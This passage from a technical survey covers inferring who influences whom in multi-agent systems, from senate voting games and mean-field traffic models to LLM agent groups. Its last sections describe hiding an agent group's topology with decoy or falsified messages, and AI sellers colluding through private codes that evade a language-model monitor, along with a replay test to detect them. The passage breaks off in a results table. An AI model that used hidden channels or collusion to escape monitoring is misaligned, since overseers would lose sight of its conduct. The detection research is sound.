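Every possible vote is an equilibrium when all weights and biases are zero, so that game fits any record. Honorio and Ortiz avoid this trivial answer by assuming that most recorded votes are drawn at random from the game's equilibria. A game with many equilibria then gives each of them a low probability. Suppose two senators always vote the same way. If each follows the other, there are only two equilibria, and each recorded vote has a probability of about one half. If all the weights and biases are zero, there are four equilibria, and the probability is one quarter.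 The best game has most of the recorded votes among its equilibria and few other equilibria.

In practice, Honorio and Ortiz predict each senator's vote from all the others' by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. In the network they inferred for the US Senate of 2007–09, senators had more links within their own party than across parties, and the Republicans were more tightly connected than the Democrats. Several prominent senators, including Obama, Clinton, Biden and McCain, had very few outgoing links, and Obama directly influenced only Russ Feingold. They suggest that these senators were busy campaigning for president and exerted their influence through others.

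They acknowledge that such models are impossible to validate, and argue instead that the results fit anecdotal evidence. The party pattern is weak evidence of influence, because two senators who hold similar views or get the same instructions from party leaders will vote alike without responding to each other.

A deeper problem is that different graphs can have exactly the same equilibria. For example, three senators might always vote together because senators 1 and 2 follow senator 3, who follows senator 1, or because senators 2 and 3 follow senator 1, who follows senator 2. In both cases the only equilibria are all three voting for and all three voting against. In *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, Ghoshal and Honorio (2016) therefore try to recover only the set of equilibria, not the links. They prove that the logistic regression method can do this exactly if, among other conditions,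 every player strictly prefers its own vote to the opposite one at every equilibrium. Without that strict preference, a tiny error in the weights could remove an equilibrium.

Knowing the equilibria is enough to predict which votes will be stable, but not what would happen if an outsider changed one. If a lobbyist makes senator 3 vote yes, the other two must also vote yes in the first graph. In the second graph nobody follows senator 3, so the other two can keep voting no. This limits one use Honorio and Ortiz have in mind for these games, predicting the effects of interventions. According to Ghoshal and Honorio, Irfan and Ortiz used such games to find a small set of senators whose votes force every other senator's vote. In the example, any one senator's equilibrium vote reveals the others', but in the second graph senator 3 can't change anyone else's vote.

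Leng and colleagues report that Garg and Jaakkola (2016) learn potential games with symmetric interactions on trees, which are connected graphs without loops. In such a game, a joint action is an equilibrium if no single player can raise the shared potential by switching actions, so the observer looks for a potential with local peaks at the recorded actions. Requiring the graph to be a tree greatly narrows the search, since only 100 million of the about 35 trillion possible graphs on ten players are trees. However, a tree can't represent three senators who all influence one another. In later work, Garg and Jaakkola relaxed these conditions by letting a player's payoff depend on an aggregate of its neighbours' actions.

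### Links with rewards of their own

If each type of link has a known meaning, the observer can use it to connect the graph to the rewards. Tang, Srishankar and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Relational Inference*, do this for traffic. Their links have types such as "follows", "yields to" and "cuts in front of", and each type has its own reward. A driver's total reward is a term for its own driving, such as keeping to the speed limit, plus the rewards from its links:

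reward of j = own term + Σ_i (reward for j's type of link with i)

The reward for following, for example, penalises a driver for leaving the lane of the car in front, getting too close to it, or keeping an unsuitable gap. The observer supplies these terms but not their weights. A link of type "none" has no reward.

The method uses an encoder network to infer the type of each link from the trajectories, as in neural relational inference. A policy network then drives the simulated cars according to those links. The rewards come from a version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the single-agent method that MA-AIRL extends. The method also favours sparse graphs to discourage unnecessary links.

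Tang and colleagues compared the method with neural relational inference in two simulated scenes with three cars each. Position errors are along the road.

| Scene | Method | Links correct | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Grounded | 100% | 0.24 m |
| Car following | Neural relational inference | 66.7% | 0.05 m |
| Lane changing | Grounded | 99.95% | 0.53 m |
| Lane changing | Neural relational inference | 55.9% | 0.11 m |

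The method with the wrong graph predicted the cars' positions about five times more accurately. It gave one pair of cars the same type of link in both directions, although only one of them could be following the other. This result supports the earlier objection to choosing a graph by how well it predicts.

The test was easy for the grounded method, because the simulated drivers had been trained on rewards of the form the method assumes, and every recording of a scene had the same true graph. A score of 100% therefore shows that the method found that one graph, not that it can detect differences between recordings. More impressively, the method still produced the right kinds of behaviour when Tang and colleagues altered the cars' starting positions, while the comparison models failed, including one trained with the true graph. For real traffic, Tang and colleagues had to use graphs they drew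 up themselves as hypotheses, based on the same knowledge of driving as the rewards. Agreement with these graphs would show that the method's results match their interpretation of traffic, but not that drivers interpret traffic the same way.

The method also assumes that the drivers maximise the sum of all their rewards. Tang and colleagues say that this isn't always true of traffic but makes training much simpler. The assumption matters for the same reason as in the quadratic game. In a line of three cars, a middle driver who is part of a team would adjust their speed to make following easier for the car behind, whereas a selfish driver would not. An observer who wrongly assumes a team will misjudge the rewards that produced the middle driver's speed.

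### Inferring who is on whose team

The opposite approach is to assume that the rewards are known and infer the teams. In the quadratic game, if both benefits are 1 and the link strength is 0.25, selfish agents would each choose 1.33 and teammates would each choose 2. An observer who knows the benefits and link strength and sees (2, 2) can therefore infer that the agents are a team.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to groups in which some members cooperate and others compete. It builds possible team structures from two planning rules. Under best response, an agent maximises its own reward and treats the others' policies as fixed. Under joint planning, the members of a team plan as if one mind controlled them all and maximised the sum of their rewards, and each then carries out its part of the plan. The rules can be nested, so agent A may plan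 its best response to B and C while expecting them to work together against it.

For each structure, the observer calculates how valuable every action would be to the agent, and assumes as before that the agent chooses more valuable actions more often. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each structure after every move, as MIRL-ToM does with its reward profiles. The observer does this separately for each agent, so it can infer that A is cooperating with B while B is acting alone.

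Shum and colleagues tested the method on nine scenes from a stag hunt played on a grid, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. Catching a hare earns one point, while catching a stag earns 20 points, which are split between the hunters who reach it together, and there must be at least two of them. The method needed only a few moves to identify the teams, and its inferences closely matched the judgments of 37 people who watched the same scenes. This agreement is good evidence that the method resembles human reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the inferences are correct, because people can be wrong about who is cooperating.

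A selfish hunter who expects someone else to go for the stag will go too, since half of the stag's 20 points is much better than the one point for a hare. She then moves like a team member. The experiments included only structures one level deep, in which a hunter who acts for herself expects the others to follow simple rules that ignore everyone else. Under this assumption, selfish hunters prefer hares, so the observer can distinguish them from a team. If selfish hunters can also expect others to cooperate, going for the stag is weaker evidence of a team.

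### Adding the instructions

Members of real teams often tell each other what to do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, asked how much hearing these instructions helps an observer. In their game, a human and a robot work together in a maze to get the human to one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems. The observer has to work out which gem the team wants.

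The model treats the team as a single agent with one goal and one plan, and combines the evidence as follows:

probability of a goal ∝ prior × chance of the instruction given the plan for that goal × chance of all the actions given that plan

To estimate the probability of the instruction, the method computes the best plan for each gem and picks out the steps where the robot has to help, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely the instruction is as a description of those steps.

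In one maze, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human could reach the green gem without help, and in the model, a human who needs no help speaks only 5% of the time, compared with 95% otherwise. The fact that the human spoke therefore makes green 19 times less likely relative to the other gems. The red gem is closer to the red door, so asking for the blue one makes red less likely too. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, which only the team's later movements can distinguish.

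Across 20 recordings, the probability that the model gave to the true goal was, on average:

| Point in the recording | With instructions | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| End | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Instructions helped greatly at the start but made almost no difference by the end. The 120 human observers showed the same pattern. At the start, they gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51 with instructions and 0.23 without.

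The instructions in all the recordings were sincere. The model cannot represent a human who asks for the blue door in order to mislead an onlooker, so such a request would push its estimate towards the wrong gems. The model is also sensitive to inefficient behaviour. Ying and colleagues noticed that its estimates could change if the human stood still for a few extra steps.

Treating the team as one agent also removes the interaction graph from the problem. If the robot unlocks the blue door after the human's request, the model uses this as evidence about the gem, whether the robot obeyed or had already planned to open that door. To find out whether the request influenced the robot, an observer would have to change or block the request and see whether the robot still went to the blue door.

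## What changes as the number of agents grows

Ying and colleagues could treat a human and a robot as a single agent because a pair has few joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and an eleventh agent multiplies that number by five. The number of possible interaction graphs grows even faster. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, each with or without a link, so there are 2⁹⁰ possible directed graphs, or about 10²⁷. An eleventh agent multiplies the number of graphs by about a million.

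This growth creates three separate costs, and a method can avoid one of them but still have to pay the others.

Computing joint behaviour takes a lot of computation because many methods repeatedly guess a reward, work out how the group would behave under it and compare the result with the recorded behaviour. With a full table of joint actions, every guess involves nearly ten million entries per state. Factorised team methods avoid the table by giving each agent a local value.

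If the observer can use the record to find each agent's incoming links separately, as regression does, a group of ten agents has only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of influences per agent, or 5,120 in total. Testing every possible graph of the whole group would take about 39 billion years at a billion graphs per second.

Even with unlimited computing power, the observer still has to gather data. A record of a million steps can contain at most about a tenth of the possible joint actions of ten agents, so the observer has to assume that the recorded joint actions are informative about the unobserved ones.

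### Sorting agents into teams

An observer can't treat agents separately when sorting them into teams, because putting an agent in one team takes it out of all the others. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) studies this problem for an observer who already has a library of team plans. The observer's record of the agents' actions is a table with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. A team plan is a smaller table that lists what each member does at each step. The observer has to choose plans with the highest possible total score, such that every recorded action belongs to exactly one plan.

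Teams can change over time. In one example, agents 1 and 2 work together for one step while agents 3 and 4 work alone. Agent 4 then joins agents 1 and 2 for the remaining three steps.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method always finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection together contain every item exactly once. They turn each item into an agent with its own sequence of actions, and each set into a team plan made up of its items' sequences. Any method that could always sort the agents into teams could therefore also solve exact cover.

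Suppose the library allows the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. An observer who starts with {3, 4, 5} leaves agents 1, 2 and 6 without a team and has to start again. In a large group, the observer may have to make hundreds of choices before discovering that an early one was wrong. Dividing the agents into allowed teams remains NP-complete even if every team has three members and no agent's sequence appears in more than three plans.

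The number of agents, rather than the length of the record, makes the problem hard. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) proves that the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the sizes of the plan library and the record if the number of agents is fixed. If that number can vary, the problem is NP-complete even for a record of one step.

Knowing something about the interaction graph helps if the teams don't change. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for fixed teams when each team has at most two agents, or when the group's social graph is a star, a path or a shallow tree. If teams can change, the problem is NP-complete even on a path.

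These results describe the worst case. In practice, an observer can often rule out many combinations early, as Banerjee and colleagues did in 2010 with a search that abandons a partial answer once it can no longer beat the best one found. Assuming a complete library of plans is the less realistic assumption, since an observer of an unfamiliar group won't have one.

### How much data a larger game needs

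*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) calculates how many records an observer with unlimited computing power needs. Each player's payoff is the sum of a term for its own action and a term for each player that influences it. The observer sees only joint actions, and each equilibrium is more likely to appear in the record than any outcome that is not an equilibrium.

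If each of n players has at most k influences, and k stays small as the group grows, the number of records needed is proportional to

k · n · (log n)²

If every player can be influenced by all the others, the number of observations needed is proportional to n² · log n, where n is the number of players. Honorio proves that, up to constant factors, this many are enough for an ideal method and no method can succeed with fewer.

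Ghoshal and Honorio obtained much smaller numbers for sparse games, using methods that also run in polynomial time. Their 2017 paper, *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, proves that for the yes-or-no voting games described earlier, about k² · log n records are enough and at least about k · log n are necessary. The logarithm makes sense because each record of a larger group also provides more information. Identifying five influences among 1,000 players takes at most about 50 bits per player, and each record supplies one bit per player.

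When a group grows from 1,000 to 2,000 players, the number of records needed rises by a factor of about 4.4 under Honorio's bound for dense graphs, 2.4 under his bound for sparse graphs, and 1.1 under the k² · log n bound.

The two sparse results seem to contradict each other, since Honorio says that no method can succeed with so few records. This is probably because they make different assumptions about noise. Honorio allows records in which equilibria are barely more common than other outcomes, while Ghoshal and Honorio treat the noise level as fixed and also assume that every player strictly prefers its own action at each equilibrium.

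With more than two actions per player, the number of influences on each player becomes the main factor in how much data is needed. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) gives a method for which about m⁴ · d⁴ · log(pd) records are enough, where p is the number of players, m the number of actions and d the largest number of influences on any player. For 1,000 players, raising d from 5 to 10 multiplies this by about 17, far more than doubling the number of players does. Like the method for votes, this one uses logistic regression, so it never has to search over whole graphs or compute an equilibrium.

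All of these results concern recovering the set of equilibria, exactly or approximately. They don't guarantee recovery of the links, because different graphs can have the same equilibria, as with the three senators who always vote together. Sparsity therefore makes it easier to learn which outcomes are stable, but not who influences whom.

### Interchangeable agents

If the agents are interchangeable, the observer needs only one policy and one reward for the whole group. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, call a model of such a group a swarMDP. It consists of:

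- the number of agents;
- a prototype agent, with a reward R(o) and a policy π(o) that depend only on its current observation o;
- a rule for how the joint state changes;
- a rule for what each agent observes.

In a flock, a bird's observation o might be the angle between its heading and the average heading of its neighbours. If two agents swap states, they must also swap observations, and the group must then behave exactly as before, except with the two agents' labels exchanged.

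An agent in a swarm can't see the whole joint state. Its local value for an observation o is therefore its expected return averaged over all the joint states it might be in when it sees o. Šošić and colleagues prove that every agent has the same local value, provided that the starting conditions don't favour any of them. The proof swaps two agents and notes that nothing else changes. This reduces the inference to a problem with one agent, which they solve by repeating three steps:

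1. Find a policy that is best for one agent when all the others follow it too.
2. Calculate the discounted total of each feature under this policy, averaged over all the agents, and compare it with the same average in the record.
3. Choose the reward weights that give the recorded behaviour the largest lead over every policy tried so far.

To find the policy in step 1, half the agents start by trying random actions while the rest take the best action known so far. All the agents add their experience to one shared table of action values, and the share of random agents falls to zero over 200 rounds. Šošić and colleagues can't prove that this method converges, but it did in all their simulations.

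The method was first tested on the Vicsek model, in which particles move at constant speed and turn towards the average heading of their neighbours, with some noise. Each of the 200 particles could observe how misaligned it was with its neighbours and choose among 13 turns. The reward learned from a single recording was highest for particles aligned with their neighbours, and particles trained on it aligned almost as well as the originals. Using data from all 200 particles worked considerably better than using data from one, so a larger group made inference easier here.

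The second test used a 100 × 100 grid of agents, each in one of two states, that copied the majority of their 24 nearest neighbours. The learned reward favoured agreement, but it was neutral for an agent that disagreed with nearly all its neighbours. That is reasonable, because such an agent can agree with nearly all of them by switching once. According to *Show me what you want* (2023), a study of designing robot swarms from demonstrations, the swarm in the earlier work reproduced both models. But neither model has a true reward, so the tests can't show whether the method would recover one.

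The swarm model assumes that all agents have the same reward, so the method can't find a leader or a member with different aims. The observer also has to specify who can see whom. In the Vicsek test, for example, the observer was told that particles respond to others within a distance of 0.1, so the interaction graph was an input to the method.

Limited sight also makes the reward more ambiguous. Ng and Russell's condition requires an agent's action to be best in every state. Some states look the same to an agent in a swarm, so its action only has to be best on average over them. Every reward that meets the stricter condition also meets this one, so the set of feasible rewards is at least as large. Šošić and colleagues also assume, as they acknowledge, that the recorded agents acted on local information. If a hidden controller was directing them, a local reward may only approximate their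 behaviour.

Later work replaced the table of values with neural networks. In *Swarm Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Biological Systems*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained one policy network and one reward network on pooled data from all the agents. In a task where agents had to gather in one place, the learned policy's return was 13.4 below the expert's with five agents and 10.0 below it with 20. The method still worked well with 20 agents, though that is a small swarm.

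### Very large populations

In a city with a million drivers, each driver cares how many cars are on a road but not whose cars they are. A mean-field game therefore replaces the other agents with the mean field μ, the share of the population in each state. With 1,000 drivers, each on one of five roads, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ joint states, but the mean field consists of five shares.

If every agent follows the policy π, the shares change according to

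μ_(t+1)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ_t(s) · π_t(a|s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ_t)

This adds up everyone who arrives in state s′, wherever they came from. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy π and a sequence of shares μ that satisfy two conditions:

- no single agent can do better than π when the population follows μ;
- the population follows μ when every agent uses π.

There may be more than one equilibrium. In a large population playing the earlier A/B game, for instance, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B.

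### A population is not one optimiser

All the agents in a mean-field game have the same reward function and the same policy, but the population can be treated as a single agent that maximises its members' average reward only if the agents are cooperating.

Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge or take a bypass. The bypass always takes 1 hour. The bridge takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. As long as x is below 1, the bridge is faster, so selfish drivers keep switching to it until everyone is on the bridge and the average journey takes 1 hour. A planner would minimise the average

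x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The planner takes into account that one more car on the bridge slows down all the others, while a selfish driver ignores this.

Now suppose an observer knows the travel times and sees everyone take the bridge. The observer wants to find out whether drivers also enjoy the view from it, and writes b for the number of hours the view is worth to them. If the population were minimising its average cost, it would minimise

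x² + (1 − x) − b·x

The slope of this is 2x − 1 − b, so x = 1 is the best choice only if b is at least 1. The observer would conclude that the view is worth an hour or more, even though the drivers may not care about it at all. An observer who considers one driver at a time would see that both routes take an hour when everyone is on the bridge, and would draw the much weaker but correct conclusion that b is at least 0.

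The error leads to bad predictions. Suppose the city introduces a bridge toll that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's delay. If they don't care about the view, half of them will move to the bypass. An observer who believes that b is 1 and that the population minimises its average cost will predict that only a quarter of them move.

Selfish drivers do behave like a single optimiser, but they minimise x²/2 + (1 − x) rather than the average journey time. The slope of this function is x − 1, the difference between the two travel times, and the function is the game's potential with its sign reversed. An observer who used it would correctly predict the effect of the toll, but one who mistook it for the average journey time would conclude that the bridge takes only x/2 hours.

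Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, identified this bias in an earlier method by Yang and colleagues. That method turns the game into a Markov decision process in which the state is the mean field, the action is a policy for the whole population, and the reward is the population's average reward. The optimal solution is therefore the social optimum. If the recorded agents were selfish, the method tends to infer a reward that differs from their true one and makes their behaviour socially optimal, much as in the example of the bridge that takes x/2 hours.

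Chen and colleagues also state that the social optimum is an equilibrium, and that if there is only one equilibrium, it is the social optimum. The bridge example contradicts this. Its only equilibrium is for everyone to take the bridge, but the social optimum is an even split between the bridge and the bypass. That split isn't an equilibrium, because each driver on the bypass could save half an hour by switching. So a unique equilibrium doesn't make it safe to treat the population as one optimiser.

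To fix this, they infer the reward of an individual agent. The method holds the mean field at its recorded values and looks for a reward under which a single agent does better with the recorded policy than with any other. They tested it on five numerical models and on simulated battles. When agents weren't fully cooperative, it recovered rewards more accurately than the population-level method and was more robust to changes in the dynamics. It did about as well as that method, with less data, when agents were cooperative.

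### Mean-field inference step by step

That method assumes agents never make mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, instead give each agent a bonus for randomising, as maximum causal entropy methods do, and fit the reward by adversarial training. They assume the resulting equilibrium is unique, which they say holds if the bonus is large compared with the rewards.

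Mean-field inference has a circularity that the single-agent version doesn't. Changing the reward changes the best policy, which changes the mean field, which changes the best policy again. Chen and colleagues break the circle by taking the mean field from the record. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, do the same for populations whose shares stay constant over time. In outline, their method works like this:

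1. Estimate the mean field from how often the recorded agents are in each state.
2. Estimate the discounted total of each feature from the same trajectories.
3. Hold the mean field fixed, so that one agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and find its best policy under the current reward plus the bonus for randomising.
4. Adjust the reward to bring the policy's feature totals closer to the recorded ones.
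5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they match.

The final policy must also leave the mean field unchanged when everyone follows it. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a combination of the chosen features, this policy and the recorded mean field form an equilibrium under that reward. Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same return under any such reward, so if the recorded policy was optimal, the recovered one is too. However, this result doesn't show that the method has found the true reward.

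Earlier methods of this kind mostly modelled the reward as a weighted sum of a few fixed features. Anahtarci and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. Each situation consists of a state, an action and a mean field. The reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its similarities to a set of reference situations, which allows much more complicated preferences. They tested this on a simulated traffic game in which drivers' preferences reverse from one state to another. The error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth of the error with a linear reward that had a similar number of parameters. A flexible reward should be better at capturing such reversals, so the advantage may be smaller for simpler preferences.

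In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to agents that maximise their long-run average reward without discounting the future. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the originals. Like Anahtarci and colleagues, they assume that the observer knows the mean field and the feature totals exactly. Real observers have to estimate both, and Anahtarci and colleagues leave the effect of a limited sample to future work.

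A constant mean field also limits what the observer can learn about how agents respond to crowds. Suppose the observer at the river doesn't know the travel times and sees only what drivers do when everybody is on the bridge. Their behaviour fits a bridge that takes x hours and one that always takes 1 hour equally well. Under the half-hour toll, half the drivers would leave the first bridge and all of them would leave the second. More data from the same equilibrium won't distinguish the two. The observer needs to see the population at a different mean field, for instance after the city introduces the toll.

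### Who is linked to whom

The mean field records how many agents are in each state but not which agents affect one another. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell every day. In the first market, they form 500 pairs, and one trader in each pair tosses a coin while the other copies the result. In the second, everyone tosses their own coin. About half the traders buy in both markets, so the same mean-field model fits both. But forcing one coin-tosser to buy makes their partner buy too in the first market, whereas it affects no one else in the second.

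In a mean-field model, one agent among 1,000 can change the share of agents in each state by at most 0.001, and in the limit of an infinite population it has no effect. The most reliable way to find links is to push one agent and see who responds, but in that limit the model predicts that nobody will. The model therefore also excludes a leader. If a whole flock follows one bird, every follower flies in nearly the same direction as the flock's average. A model in which the birds respond to that average may then fit the record very well, so a good fit is not evidence that there is no leader.

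Swarm models keep slightly more of the graph, because each agent responds to its own neighbours instead of the whole population. In 10,000 simulations of the Vicsek model, Šošić and colleagues found that the longer the chain of neighbours between two particles, the less one particle's heading reveals about the other's. Ignoring direct influence between distant agents may therefore cause little error if all influence is local, but it would be a serious mistake in a group whose members can send messages to anyone.

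Sparse games keep individual links, though different sets of links may explain the same equilibria. An observer who has trajectories can combine the two approaches by assuming that all agents follow the same law of interaction but have different links. Lang and colleagues' regression does this with a separate weight for each ordered pair of agents, so a group of 1,000 has 999,000 weights. If each agent is influenced by only five others, only 5,000 of those weights are nonzero, but the observer still has to find out which ones.

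## Inferring the links between language-model agents

A language model writes text in reply to text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, tools such as a web browser or code editor, and a program that feeds it new input and carries out its tool calls. Several agents can share a task. For example, one can write code while another tests it.

The joint trajectory of a group of language-model agents is a log of text and tool calls. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a list of agents and their roles, a stream of time-stamped messages, the tool results, and the state of anything outside the group. The log contains no positions or speeds, so an observer can't fit a law of motion to it. But it can be more complete than any film of a flock. A language-model agent responds only to its input and to chance, so an observer who has saved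 the input has everything the agent perceived. The observer can also give the model the same input again with one sentence changed, which isn't possible with a bird.

### Designed links and effective links

The developer of such a group usually decides in advance who receives whose messages. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, define this designed graph by what goes into each agent's input:

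output of i = model(role of i, task, outputs of the agents linked to i)

A link from j to i means that the program passes j's output to i. The graph has no loops, so each agent runs after the agents whose output it receives. The developer has written the graph down, so researchers can check an observer's guess against it, which they can't do for a flock of starlings.

A designed link passes messages from one agent to another, but the receiver can ignore them. Liu and colleagues describe a log in which a group is building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asks for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester can read this request through a designed link, but the request has no visible effect. The tester adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the reviewer accepts them in the next review.

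An effective link from j to i exists if changing j's message would change what i does. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured something close to this in groups of six GPT-3.5 agents answering multiple-choice questions. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer to a question the group had got right, and recorded whether the group's final answer became wrong. They also forced correct answers on questions the group had got wrong.

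A forced error had up to 19% less effect in a chain than in a group where everyone was linked, and a forced correct answer had about 10% more effect in the fully linked group. These scores give less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often the final answer changed must have been larger. The designed graph clearly matters, but this test can miss an effective link, because an agent may change its neighbour's answer without changing the group's, for example if the group takes a majority vote.

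### From similar texts to predicted links

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, tried to infer the designed graph from what the agents write. Their observer can send questions to the group and read its final answers, but cannot see its logs or settings. They show that such an observer can sometimes also obtain the intermediate agents' outputs, in the order the agents finished, and they start the inference from this ordered list of texts. Their questions also made the agents rely more on one another's outputs, so an observer who only watched the group might do worse.

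The observer expects an agent's output to resemble the outputs it has read. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two lists are similar enough, the observer predicts a link between the agents that produced the texts and infers its direction from the order of the texts.

Agents can write similar texts without communicating, which makes the links between them hard to infer. They are often copies of the same model working on the same task, and their shared training makes them choose the same approach, examples and even phrases. This shared training is a common driver, like the beacon that made one robot appear to follow the other.

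Wu and colleagues deal with this by training two networks to split each list of numbers into two parts, one meant to contain whatever all the outputs have in common and the other as little of that as possible. A third network has to reconstruct the original list from both parts, which prevents the first two from discarding information. The researchers also ask a larger language model which links look most likely, and use its answers as rough training labels. They then compare only the parts that the agents don't all share.

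This correction could also remove real influence. If one agent has an idea and sends it to everybody, the idea appears in every output and looks just like an effect of shared training. An observer who can run the model can control for shared training more directly by giving fresh copies the same task without any messages and seeing how similar their outputs are.

Randomness helps here too, as the first robot's mistakes did. Two copies of a model with the same input and no randomness would write the same text, so we couldn't tell from their agreement whether they had communicated. If one agent randomly makes an unusual arithmetic mistake and a later agent repeats it, a link between them is much more likely.

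Wu and colleagues tested their method on groups whose graphs had been optimised by three automatic design methods. They used 100 tasks from each of four sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average AUC was 0.87 and the highest was 0.99. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and the best method for the village friendships discussed earlier got 0.576.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate graph, especially in a large group. Suppose 1,000 agents run in a fixed order, with 5,000 real links among the 499,500 possible ones. An observer who detects 90% of the real links and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones has an AUC of over 0.9, but reports about 25,000 false links and only 4,500 real ones.

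### Decoy links

The edge-level F1 score takes false links into account. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real, recall is the share of real links that the observer predicts, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a group has four links and the observer predicts five, three of them correctly, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The observer with 25,000 false links would score about 0.26.

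In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this score to test a defence against such inference. They assumed that the observer already had the agents' messages in order. They arranged the agents in chains, trees and stars, then added decoy links that carried plausible but unnecessary messages. The decoys lowered the F1 of Wu and colleagues' method from over 0.87 to 0.62. When the language model GPT-5.4 read the messages and guessed the links, the decoys lowered its score from over 0.62 to below 0.38.

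Cheung and colleagues call the 0.87 oracle performance, a best case that a real observer might not reach. Part of the score may also come from the order of the messages. In a chain, an observer who links each message to the next scores 1 without reading any of them. In a tree of five agents, which has four of the ten possible links, an observer who predicts all ten scores 0.57.

The agents do send and receive the decoy messages, but the score counts them as errors because they weren't in the original design, so the fall to 0.62 doesn't mean that the method stopped detecting communication. If the tree of five agents has three decoys and an observer correctly identifies every message, only four of the seven links the observer reports count as right, and the F1 is 0.73. The decoys mainly make it harder to tell which messages matter.

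Cheung and colleagues selected decoys that barely changed the receiver's reply, then ran each task ten times with them and ten times without. In all 18 combinations of model, graph and question set, the final outputs were statistically equivalent within a margin set in advance. However, agents in a chain using Llama 3.1 8B solved 86.5% of one set of mathematics problems with decoys and 82.1% without, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

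When observers expected decoys and tried to remove suspicious messages before inferring the graph, F1 fell further, from 0.63 to about 0.5, because they also removed many genuine messages. The decoy defence also worked on MetaGPT, a software-writing system with four roles.

He and colleagues go further and falsify the text shown to outsiders, so that it contains signs of a different graph from the one the agents use. They report that this makes inference much less accurate with little loss of performance on the task. An outsider who analyses this text may therefore recover a graph that the group never used, however good the method is.

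Recovering the designed graph can also help developers find out why a group fails. Liu and colleagues' method extracts relations between agents from the log, including those where an agent reads a shared message board without being named as a receiver. It then classifies the group's structure as one of four types. On 851 logs, telling a small language model the true type raised its average F1 across 14 kinds of failure from 0.173 to 0.350, and telling it the inferred type raised it to 0.346. But the model also received a table of how often each failure occurs with each type of structure, so part of the gain may have come from knowing which failures are common.

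### Replaying an agent's input

The observer can find an effective link by replaying an agent's saved input with one message altered and checking whether the agent's action changes. This is like pushing one agent on the line and watching another, except that the observer can repeat the same moment as often as needed.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses replay to look for private channels. Two agents may share a convention that gives an ordinary-looking message a meaning only they know. If an observer rewords the message without changing its ordinary meaning, most readers should react as before, but a partner who relies on the exact wording may not.

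The test compares two listeners. One is the intended partner. The other is an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes. For each listener, the observer collects several replies to the original message and several to the reworded one, and calculates the total variation distance between them:

(1/2) · Σ over actions of |share with the original − share with the rewording|

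If a seller lowers its price in four of five replies to the original message but in only one of five replies to the reworded one, and keeps its price the same in the rest, the distance is 0.6. Small samples differ by chance, so the observer subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the original message. The test result is the partner's distance minus the outsider's.

Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all using the same model. Each market lasted ten trading hours, and every seller could send the others one message an hour. In most of the markets, two sellers had a bonus that depended on their joint profit. Some of these pairs also had a private code, some had a seller that stated its intentions openly, and some had both. There were ten markets of each kind, and a separate language model read every seller's messages and judged whether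 there was collusion.

| Market | Partner minus outsider | 95% interval | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
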